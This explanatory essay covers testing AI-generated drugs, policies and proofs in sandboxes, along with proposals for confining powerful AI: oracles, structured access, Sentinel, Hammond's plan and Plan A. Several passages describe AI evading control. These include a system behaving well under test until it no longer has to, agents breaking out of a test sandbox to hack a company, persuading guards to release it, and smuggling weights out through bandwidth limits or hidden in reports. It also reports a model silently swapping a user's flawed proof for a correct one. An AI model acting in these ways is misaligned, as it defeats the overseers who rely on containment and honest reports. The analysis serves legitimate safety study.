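# Testing AI's discoveries and policies in controlled settings before wider release

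## What it means to test an AI's ideas before release

Sandboxed deployment means using an AI system for real work in a setting with limited users, connections and effects, so that people can test its output before it spreads. The work may be designing molecules, searching software for flaws or drafting a tax law. In each case, a capable AI system can produce proposals much faster than anyone can check them, and a wrong proposal can do damage if it is used unchecked.

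In drug discovery, for example, a research group might ask an AI system for molecules that could block an enzyme the malaria parasite depends on, and receive a thousand candidates. A filter, which could be a computer simulation or a chemist with a list of known poisons, discards most of them within days. The rest go into a contained trial. A laboratory makes each compound and tests it on parasites in a dish, then on animals, and a hospital gives the best one or two to a small number of volunteers whom doctors watch closely. Each compound that gets this far then faces a release gate, a decision point with stated criteria, such as clearing the infection in nine out of ten patients and causing no liver damage. If the compound meets the criteria, it goes to more people. If it doesn't, the group drops it or returns to laboratory testing.

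A tax rule can be tested in the same way. An AI system drafts several hundred ways of taxing second homes, economists reject those that break existing law or lose money in a model of the housing market, and one town tries the best remaining option for two years. The town's trial is a pilot, a small test with real users or citizens that helps someone decide whether to extend a tool or policy. Here the legislature decides, using criteria it set before the pilot began. Policies are harder to test than molecules, partly because the town can't undo two years of altered house prices the way the laboratory could clean up after an experiment.

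### The system, the idea and the rule

A trial before release can test the AI system, an idea it produced, or a rule for how people use it. For a satnav, testing the system could mean checking whether it keeps working in a tunnel. Testing an idea could mean checking whether a shortcut it suggests is faster, and testing a rule could mean checking whether drivers should be allowed to type in an address while moving.

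In the malaria project, the group would test the system by checking whether it invents references or leaks confidential data, and the idea by giving the compound to infected mice. It would test the rule by finding out whether, for instance, one chemist's signature on each synthesis order is enough to catch a dangerous compound. (The tax on second homes is a rule in the ordinary sense of the word. Here it counts as an idea, because an AI system proposed it and the pilot tests whether it works.)

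Evidence about an AI system carries over poorly to its individual ideas, and vice versa. A system can pass every safety test and still propose a useless drug. One drug that works is weak evidence about the system, since a system that is wrong 98% of the time will still sometimes be right. An untrusted system may also produce a good idea, as long as people can check it without relying on the system.

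Published definitions tend to focus on testing AI systems and the rules that govern them. *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), a survey of 90 sandboxes in 39 countries by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank, defines an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing "AI systems, use cases, or related governance approaches". That list doesn't obviously include an AI's ideas, such as a new molecule or a new tax. Ideas have their own, older testing institutions, such as drug trials and policy pilots, and much of the difficulty in sandboxed deployment comes from combining these with AI sandboxes.

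### What people mean by "sandbox"

A technical sandbox is a computing environment cut off, wholly or partly, from other systems and the internet. A simple example is an old laptop with the wifi switched off, used to open a suspicious attachment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds much more elaborate sandboxes for testing AI agents, which are models that can run code and operate other software. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set-up in which the model runs outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, the testing software runs it inside the sandbox, so a destructive command damages only a disposable machine. The institute classifies isolation along three axes, which testers can adjust separately: which tools the model may use, how well the set-up stops it from breaking out into the host computer, and how much access it has to other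 systems over the network.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a firm tries a product under supervision for a limited time, sometimes with certain legal rules relaxed. It may involve no special computers. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, gives the example of a firm that offers automated investment advice to a limited number of customers, with a human adviser reviewing each piece of advice before any money moves. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, says there is no universally accepted definition, but treats temporary flexibility or waivers as a main part of the idea. That emphasis can mislead slightly, because the waiver is the only tool the FCA planned to use that sets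 a rule aside. A restricted authorisation lets a new firm do just enough business to run its test, individual guidance explains how existing rules apply, and a letter promising no enforcement action covers tests that the regulator already thinks are within the rules.

The third arrangement is restricted release, in which a developer gives a model to selected users, under conditions, before or instead of releasing it to the public. Games companies do this when they invite a few thousand players to try an unfinished game. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) might start with the firms that maintain widely used software, so that they can fix flaws before others learn to find them. Restricted release limits who has access to the model, but they may run it on ordinary computers with a full internet connection, under ordinary law.

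Each of these arrangements can be used with or without the others. A bank in a regulatory sandbox could test a chatbot on real customers over the open internet, and a laboratory could run a model on an isolated computer without any regulator knowing. So saying that someone "sandboxed" an AI system leaves most questions about the risk unanswered.

### Why testing becomes the bottleneck

Suppose the AI system in the malaria example returns 1,000 proposals, of which 20 (2%) are right and 980 are wrong. The group has a decent test, which passes 90% of the right proposals and only 5% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the group tests every proposal without filtering them first.) The test passes 18 right proposals and 49 wrong ones, so only 27% of the compounds that pass actually work.

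People tend to find this surprising because the test is a good one, catching 95% of wrong proposals. But wrong proposals outnumber right ones by 49 to 1 (the base rate), so more wrong proposals than right ones still pass. A right proposal is 18 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (90% divided by 5%), so passing the test raises the odds that a proposal is right from 1:49 to 18:49. A second, independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324:49, so about 87% of the proposals that pass both tests are right. However, the two tests together reject roughly four of the twenty good compounds.

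| Stage | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one test | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After a second, independent test | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| After a second test that shares a flaw with the first | 16.2 | 21.5 | 43% |

The 87% figure assumes that the two tests are independent. Suppose instead that both use the same line of cells, and that 20 of the 49 wrong compounds passed the first test only because those cells differ from the cells in a human body. All 20 will pass the second test for the same reason, along with 5% of the other 29. Only 43% of the survivors will then be right, even though each has passed two tests. In the worst case, the second test repeats the first exactly, and the share of right compounds stays at 27%. A less accurate second test can be more useful if it errs for different reasons. If it passed 80% of the right compounds and 20%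 of the wrong ones, independently of the first test, it would bring the share to about 60%.

The 5% also assumes that wrong proposals haven't been shaped to pass the test, but they may have been. If developers have tuned the AI system against the test, or against something close to it, the system will have got better at producing proposals that pass, which aren't necessarily right. If the share of wrong proposals that pass rises from 5% to 20%, only about 8% of the proposals that pass the first test are right.

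If a faster AI system produces 10,000 proposals with the same hit rate, every count rises tenfold, but the share that is right after one test is still 27%. If the laboratory can test only 1,000 compounds a year, the other 9,000 wait. Testing then limits the speed of discovery, and generating proposals faster only lengthens the queue. A better filter helps. If a cheap simulation cuts 1,000 proposals to 100 and keeps 15 of the 20 right ones, the laboratory has a tenth of the work, and about 76% of what passes its first test is right. However, five good compounds are discarded without a laboratory test, and the calculation again assumes that the simulation and the laboratory err independently. How much testing limits discovery depends on the field. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in seconds, while the tax pilot takes two years however quickly the drafts arrive.

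### Where the practice comes from

Medicine developed staged testing long before there were AI systems to test. After the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, the US Congress in 1962 required drug makers to show by controlled studies that a drug works before they sell it. Testing usually has three phases, and more people take the drug only as the evidence for it grows. In the first phase, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to learn what dose the body tolerates. In the second, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for signs that it helps. In the third, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

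The wish for a place to try out technology in general is a looser precedent. On 15 May 2013 Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, answered questions after his keynote at the company's developer conference and complained that many things worth trying were illegal. Reports of what he said next differ. The Seasteading Institute, which campaigns for new communities at sea, has "maybe we should set aside some small part of the world". HuffPost has "a small part of the word", evidently a misprint. Reason's *Google CEO Larry Page Supports "Free Cities" Model* shortens it to "a part of the world". In both longer transcriptions, Page grants that regulation has a point because "we don't want our world to change too fast". Reason's version has "we don't want to change the world", which drops the remark about speed and changes the sense more than the other differences do.

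Page's model was Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert, which he liked because people can try things there and nobody has to go. He wanted technologists to find out how a new thing affects people and society before deploying it in "the normal world". In the three reports, he doesn't mention a supervisor or any test that the new thing must pass before wider release.

British officials supplied those parts two years later, drawing on medicine. The UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's *FinTech Futures*, a March 2015 report on financial technology, recommended adopting clinical trials in finance. Firms would begin with computer modelling, without customers, then pilot a product with real customers under ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and close oversight by regulators. The FCA published its plan for a sandbox that November and opened it to applications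 in June 2016.

According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied to the first two rounds and the regulator accepted 50. Of those, 41 had tested or were testing. Every firm needed an exit plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan because it attracted too few customers. About 90% of the firms that finished a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and about a third had changed their business model significantly in the process.

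The FCA read these figures as early signs of success. They show that firms learned something and got to market, but they are weak evidence that the products were good for customers. There was no comparison group, and a 90% pass rate means either that earlier screening was very good or that the test did little to stop bad products. The test was also less strict than in medicine, where a drug company can't decide for itself whether to launch. Under the 2015 plan, the regulator reviews the firm's final report and the firm then makes that decision, though a firm with a restricted authorisation must still get the restrictions lifted.

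### Fidelity and containment

A good trial needs both fidelity and containment. Fidelity is how closely the test setting resembles the world in which people will use the idea. Containment means the measures that keep a trial's effects from reaching people or systems outside it. More containment usually means less fidelity, because the usual way to contain a trial is to leave out part of the real world, and that part may affect the result.

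The FCA faced this problem when it considered how to protect customers. One option was to copy clinical trials and test only on people who had given informed consent. But the regulator expected people to behave differently if they knew they were in a test, and cautious people to opt out, so the results would come from customers who were unusually bold and on their guard. Page's volunteers in the desert would have the same problem to a greater degree. Another option was a virtual sandbox, where firms try their products on public or shared data without entering the market. The FCA saw no risk to customers in this option, but listed as a drawback that firms could not test on people who were unaware of the test. The regulator was willing to consider real tests on unaware customers if the safeguards were sufficient, and acknowledged that customers would lose out if they were not.

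Keeping a trial small is the most common form of containment, but small trials can miss rare harms. If an advice tool ruins one customer in every 1,000, a trial with 300 customers has a 74% chance of showing no such case (0.999^300), yet releasing the tool to ten million people would ruin about 10,000 of them. A small trial also can't show effects that arise only when many people use the tool. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority wanted to limit the scale of testing so that no test could endanger the financial system. That is surely right, but it also means that no such test can show what happens when half the country follows the same automated advice on the same morning.

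Technical sandboxes can also sacrifice realism for safety. AISI built its toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes let an agent run code safely but denied it the internet or a file system. An agent without the internet can't attack anyone's server, but its testers can't find out whether it would, or whether it can do the many ordinary jobs that involve looking something up. The Datasphere Initiative lists limited opportunities to test in real-world conditions among the things that discourage companies from joining AI sandboxes.

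But some tests are less realistic than containment requires. The OECD reports a case from a testing pilot run by Singapore, in which a chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin. Leaving Mandarin out of the trial would have made it less realistic and no safer. Testers probably miss many easy ways like this to make trials more realistic, because they test with the users they happen to have.

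When containment and realism do conflict, the usual approach is to loosen containment gradually as evidence comes in, as drug testing does. Tests in dishes are safe but unrealistic, tests in mice are less safe but more realistic, and a trial with several thousand patients is close to real use. The first person to take the drug still has to rely on results from mice. Policies often lack these intermediate steps, and their effects spread beyond the test area. If one town taxes second homes, some buyers will buy in the next town instead. The pilot then shows a sharp fall in purchases, much of which would not happen under a national tax, because there would be no untaxed town nearby. House prices also rise in the next town, which never agreed to take part.

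## Proposals to use powerful AI in science and government first

Several writers have proposed that scientists or officials use the most powerful AI systems before everyone else, or under different conditions. The proposals differ in who would get the AI, where it would run, what could leave that place and who would decide. The writers worried mainly about dangerous AI systems and wrote much less about how to check a drug or a tax that a system proposes.

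### An AI that only answers questions

The oldest of these ideas is the oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Its operators keep it on isolated computers, let out only its answers and decide what to do with them. Chemists in the malaria project could ask an oracle for molecules that block the parasite's enzyme, but the oracle could not order the ingredients.

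Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could have goals its makers never intended and pursue them through its choice of answers. Resetting it after each question would give it less chance to study the person asking. But isolation does little good if the operators carry out bad advice, so the three also looked at ways to control the system's goals.

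Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, would rather build a system that has no goals of its own. He and his colleagues describe such a system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty, so the system gives its answers as probabilities. For example, after weighing several theories of how an enzyme works, it might estimate a 30% chance that a compound blocks the enzyme. Bengio and his colleagues want researchers to use the system to speed up science and to block an AI agent's actions when the chance of harm is too high.

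Honest probabilities would help with the testing bottleneck, because a laboratory could start with the compounds most likely to work. Researchers could also check whether about three in ten of the compounds given a 30% chance do work. But that check needs many similar questions with known results, so it would be of little use to a government with a one-off question, such as whether a new tax will cause a banking crisis. It is also hard to confirm from outside that a very capable predictor has no stake in what people do with its predictions.

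In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, published a related scenario called Tool AI. In it, controllable systems with limited agency give people many of the benefits they expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people at most mental work). The announcement names no group that should have these systems first. A co-author commented that the experts interviewed for the scenario mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution, which keeps open the option of building AGI later.

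### Laboratories and controlled access

A developer can also let outsiders study a model without handing it over. Toby Shevlane calls this structured access in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, which he wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The best example at the time was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers sent text to GPT-3 over the internet and received its output, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI set rules, watched for violations and could end people's access.

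Shevlane's argument starts from the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see what a technology does, they can no longer undo it. A developer that publishes a model for download can't get it back, but withholding the model altogether prevents outside researchers from finding its faults. Structured access avoids both problems. Shevlane wanted to extend it so that researchers could send in code that examines the inside of the model and get back only the results, or study copies saved at earlier stages of training. He also suggested that a neutral third party, rather than the developer, could decide which uses to allow. Anthropic followed the same pattern in 2026 when it kept Claude Mythos Preview on its own terms and gave access to selected users.

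However, people who lose access to a model keep what they have already learned from it. A chemist who has used the model to find a new poison will still know about the poison after losing their account. Structured access therefore controls the AI system much better than it controls the ideas the system produces. The research Shevlane has in mind is also mostly on the model itself, such as measuring how truthful or biased it is.

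The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, wanted governments to do more of this work themselves. In 2023 it proposed Sentinel, a British national laboratory that would test, understand and control advanced AI, with other countries free to join. Companies would give Sentinel the code and other details of their models, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law. A technical expert would run it with unusual freedom from civil-service rules. It would need high security to contain dangerous models and stop hostile groups from stealing them. As a guide to cost, TBI cited the roughly £1 billion a year that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had been spending.

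Sentinel would keep some of its tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. One of TBI's options would also require companies to run Sentinel's tests before supplying any model above a certain capability to a member government. This would make release depend on testing, but it works against government going first, since officials would have to wait for the results like any other customer. AISI, which Britain set up later that year, does part of the job TBI described.

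Samuel Hammond, an economist, proposed something larger in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The US government would build its own data centres with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, and officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee them. Companies could go on building products with existing models as they liked. To train models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, the best model of the time, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept safety tests and outside audits. The riskiest training could happen only inside the government's data centres. (Every frontier model today is far stronger than GPT-4. Hammond expected the thresholds to need changing, though he was thinking of more efficient training methods that would lower them.)

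Under Hammond's proposal, outside scientists would get testbeds for examining the insides of large models, and the government would train its own models for work with sensitive data. Hammond doesn't describe how a model or a discovery would leave the secure data centres, or what checks it would have to pass first. The Department of Energy later got a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, but its main purpose is to speed up science.

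Hammond's plan would also speed up the development of dangerous AI. He wanted the government to spend billions of dollars training models bigger than any company could justify, so that researchers would learn what such models can do years before they reached the market. He accepted that this might create a superintelligence by accident. If controlling AI is as hard as the pessimists think, he argued, then either everyone will die anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting it down. He left out a third possibility, that without the project companies would take five more years to build the same model and safety researchers would use that time well.

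### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario running from 2026 to 2040, which the AI Futures Project's announcement post, *AI 2040* (2026), calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives the timetable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those AI systems to work on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) and most other problems.

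The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes where the AI runs. Training and experiments happen in research data centres. Ordinary use happens in separate data centres that can run only approved models. The rules then depend on what people use the AI for:

| Use | Where it runs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Research data centres | Strict controls on the AI itself |
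| Dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, or building robots and chips | Data centres for ordinary use | The operator must log what the AI does |
| Everything else, including most medicine and law | Data centres for ordinary use | Older models may run without anyone keeping records |

Scientists and governments get no general priority here. Anyone can buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, as the companies' own researchers do. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in favour of the idea, says that anyone can run any experiment an AI researcher can run. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, does want some uses to come before others. He says in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that it would be much better if AI companies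 automated other jobs first and their own last, because an AI that does AI research can speed up the development of its successors.

Almost all research findings, including code, may leave the research data centres. The main exception is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copied them could run the model without safeguards. To stop the weights leaking, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and makes all of it public.

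Alexander writes that copying the weights out over the network would take decades. At the limit of one megabyte per second, about 32 terabytes can leave in a year, so he is right only if the weights take up several hundred terabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes and could leave in 23 days if nothing else used the connection. Models in the 2030s may be much bigger, and someone might notice three weeks of strange traffic. But the limit seems less safe than Alexander suggests, especially if the weights could be hidden inside ordinary-looking reports, a danger the supplement raises about a different version of the plan.

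The supplement also considers keeping researchers and computers inside a guarded site. In one version, researchers come and go, and auditors send out partly censored reports. In a stricter version, nobody leaves and only finished models get out, to the data centres for ordinary use. Its authors, who say they aren't security experts, guess that about 67% of new AI methods would leak under the open plan, 47% under the version with censored reports and 14% under the stricter one. They still prefer the open plan because they fear bad regulation more than secret rival projects, and expect regulators to do better when outsiders can see the evidence.

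For robots and factories, Alexander describes an arrangement in which countries would confine AI-driven economic growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor closely. This is close to Larry Page's wish to set aside a small part of the world, but it adds supervision. The zones would contain a dangerous factory better than a dangerous product, because the factories would make things to sell outside the zone.

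| Proposal | Who uses the AI | Where it runs | What may leave | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle AI | Its operators | Isolated computers | Answers | The operators |
| Structured access | Approved researchers and firms | The developer's computers | Answers and test results | The developer, perhaps later a neutral body |
| Sentinel | Laboratory staff and partners | A secure national laboratory | Advice to regulators | The laboratory and member governments |
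| Hammond's riskiest tier | Company researchers under official oversight | Air-gapped government data centres | Not specified | Project officials |
| Plan A | Nearly everyone | Monitored data centres | Answers and most research, but no weights | National regulators, then bargaining between governments |

### What confinement buys

The case for confining powerful AI at first is much like the case for testing drugs in stages and widening access as evidence comes in. Confined use also brings some benefits straight away, such as promising drugs or repaired software flaws.

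One weakness is that a small group may learn slowly. If 200 scientists each spend one day a week with a confined system, they will use it for about 10,000 days in a year. If a company releases the system to a million people, it gets a hundred times as much use on the first day. Most of those people aren't looking for faults, but they will try things no scientist would think of. Hammond grants that companies learn a lot by releasing models while they are still fairly weak. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* treats direct use by the public as perhaps the most important form of transparency, well ahead of published test results. Confinement makes more sense when one bad outcome would be terrible than when there are many small faults to find.

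Time also helps only with faults that testing can reveal. Kokotajlo warns about hidden failures. An AI system that is clever enough to know it is being tested, and has goals its makers wouldn't like, could behave well until it no longer had to. Ten years of good behaviour in a sealed laboratory would then prove little about how it would behave outside.

Most ideas don't have this problem. A molecule can't behave well for the duration of a trial because it wants doctors to approve it.

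Computer code is the main exception, because a program can contain a flaw that has no effect until a certain date. For drugs and materials, confining the AI's ideas works better than confining the AI system, although most of these proposals focus on the system.

Confinement can also fail. Kokotajlo gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long investigation of how the US could run a project much like Hammond's, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists and reported severe weaknesses in the security of frontier AI. Even with an air gap, which stops data from crossing a network, an employee can carry a secret out.

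### Persuasion and judgement

An AI can do harm without escaping if it persuades someone to do the harm for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested a version of this in the 2000s by playing a confined AI in text conversations, and he persuaded some of the people playing his guards to let him out. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* counts these experiments as a strong reason to expect sandboxing to fail. They are fairly weak evidence, because there were only a few games and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret. However, an AI could be more persuasive than a human, and it would need a guard to give in only once.

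Plan A would have other AI systems, from different companies and countries, watch the confined ones and report anything suspicious to people. According to an unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario, Plan A also holds that publishing the details of training would make it harder for a company or government to build in a hidden bias. Publishing them would help less if the AI had learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it, because the records might not show it.

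Plan A also depends on AI being persuasive. Alexander describes a future in which AI forecasters advise voters and politicians and convince them that good policies will work. It would be safer to judge such a forecaster by its record than by its arguments. If it has made 500 predictions about past policies and most came true, a town council has some reason to listen to it. Similarly, the group can judge the malaria compound by its effect in mice rather than by the AI's explanation.

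Some ideas are too complicated for people to judge, but people often manage without understanding why something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. Relying on results is harder when an idea's effects take decades to appear, or when people can try it only once, such as handing control of a country's nuclear weapons to an AI (which happens around 2040 in the Plan A scenario).

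A comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026), a survey of responses, considers an AI that designs its own successor and explains the design in a way that hardly anyone can follow. The commenter expects Plan A's safeguards to stop the AI from building the successor until people understand the whole technique. This rule is sensible for AI successors, but applying it to science in general would delay useful discoveries. It would have kept aspirin off the market until the 1970s, when researchers worked out how it acts on the body. A good trial should be enough for most drugs, even when their mechanism is unknown.

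Experts may also understand an idea and still disagree about it. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. Everyone can see the research, but that doesn't settle the dispute, and the two presidents eventually negotiate over it by phone.

### Who gets the head start

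If scientists and officials use the best AI first, they gain an advantage over everyone else. A finance ministry could use an AI that predicts markets to help its friends, and a governing party could use powerful AI to win elections. Hammond saw government models as a hedge against the power of companies, but a government that owns the strongest AI also needs limits on its power.

Plan A raises the same worry and gives it as one reason for wide access. The hope is that many companies in many countries will have similar AI, so that no single group can dominate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that because this access would run through monitored data centres, governments could read almost everything people do with AI. According to the critique, the plan guarantees freedom from record-keeping for at most 100,000 top-end chips' worth of computing but allows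 100 billion chips' worth without that guarantee, so the guaranteed private share would be about one part in a million.

One of the scenario's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. If so, a larger share seems clearly better, since the plan would lose little. Another commenter raised a harder problem. The people running any plan to spread power could switch to a nearly identical plan in which they keep the power, and they have every reason to prefer it. The authors' best answer is that the public could see the switch happening, but whether the public could stop it depends on the country.

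Smaller schemes could use more ordinary remedies, such as having Shevlane's neutral third party choose which laboratories get access, publish the list and hear appeals. A group of malaria researchers in Nairobi could then appeal if every place went to universities in Boston.

### Rivals who don't wait

A country that confines its best AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Hammond replied that AGI was coming anyway, barring an implausible worldwide crackdown, so the US should reach it early under controlled conditions. This works only if the controls hold, because a rival that steals the weights from the government's data centre gets a model that the country's own scientists may not yet be allowed to use.

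Plan A tries to remove the race instead. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of the world's AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. In a comment on Mowshowitz's survey, someone speaking for the Plan A team gives such a project about a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then. By these estimates, cheating is a much smaller problem than keeping the agreement in force.

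The critique explains why the agreement might be hard to maintain. Each side could destroy the other's new data centres, but the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that happens. The scenario's author answered that even a loose agreement would improve on the present situation, and invited better suggestions. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. If he is right about that reliance, a country in the lead can confine its best systems for a while without needing anyone else's agreement.

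### The cost of waiting

Delaying useful inventions can also lead to deaths. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so each year of delay to a drug that would prevent one in ten of those deaths would mean about 60,000 more people dying. Alexander takes this seriously, and adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that better AI might help to prevent. He replies that Plan A would still be very fast by ordinary standards, with a cure for cancer by 2035. He admits that this depends on superintelligence being near, and writes that he is wrong about everything if AI is going to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s. Someone who expects slow progress should therefore count the delay as a real loss and the protection as worth much less.

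The length of the delay also depends on which part of the work the rules slow down. The malaria compound needs years of trials whether or not the AI that designed it is confined, so confining the AI may add almost no delay if the group has access from the start. But a group that waits two years for access loses two years, and in mathematics or software, where checking can be quick, that wait could be most of the total time. The objection is therefore strongest against schemes that admit only a few laboratories. It is much weaker against Plan A's rules on use, which would let most medical researchers start at once and would require those working on dangerous diseases to accept logging of the AI's actions.

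## Proofs and algorithms that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs and short computer programs are the easiest of an AI's ideas to test. A wrong proof doesn't injure anyone, so the test needs very little containment, and a computer can often run it. The hard part is making sure the computer tests the right thing.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. Someone writes the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, and a small core program accepts or rejects the proof. The example below proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the theorem is that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n).

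```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha]
  rw [hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

Each line that begins with "rw" (for "rewrite") replaces an expression with an equal one, and Lean tracks what is left to prove.

| Line | What it does | What is left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | a + b = 2(m + n) |
| rw [ha] | Replaces a with 2m | 2m + b = 2(m + n) |
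| rw [hb] | Replaces b with 2n | 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) |
| rw [Nat.mul_add] | Multiplies out the bracket | Nothing, because both sides are now the same |

If the theorem had claimed that a + b equals 2mn, Lean would have stopped with an error at the last line, because there would be no bracket to multiply out.

Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so it can be used on proofs from untrusted authors. A reader still has to check whether the proof uses the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or relies on assumptions the author added.

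Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs that a computer can check. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls writing them excruciatingly tedious. AI systems can now do much of this work, which is why a company can publish hundreds of formal proofs at once.

### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who used them for a company's income and costs could prove that income minus costs is never below zero, even if the company loses money. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

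Lean also does not check the version of the proof that people read. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is ever negative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write this proof in Lean. The model found the right factorisation and returned a different, correct proof, which Lean accepted.

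The chatbot had met the stated test of producing code that Lean accepts. But a user who wanted to know whether their own argument was sound could easily have concluded that it was.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever finish), which no computer can solve in every case. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that translations of ordinary papers usually go wrong. Human translators also face the same ambiguities.

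### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It sorted them into 372 families, each with a main result and any companion arguments or alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

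OpenAI published the proofs but did not let anyone outside the company run the model that wrote them. The company told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is about what the model can do unaided, and a proof can be correct whether or not the model had help.

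About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A day after publishing three mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew them because of a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says that its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while other reports credit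 outside experts. If the audit did find them, OpenAI could have run it before publishing.

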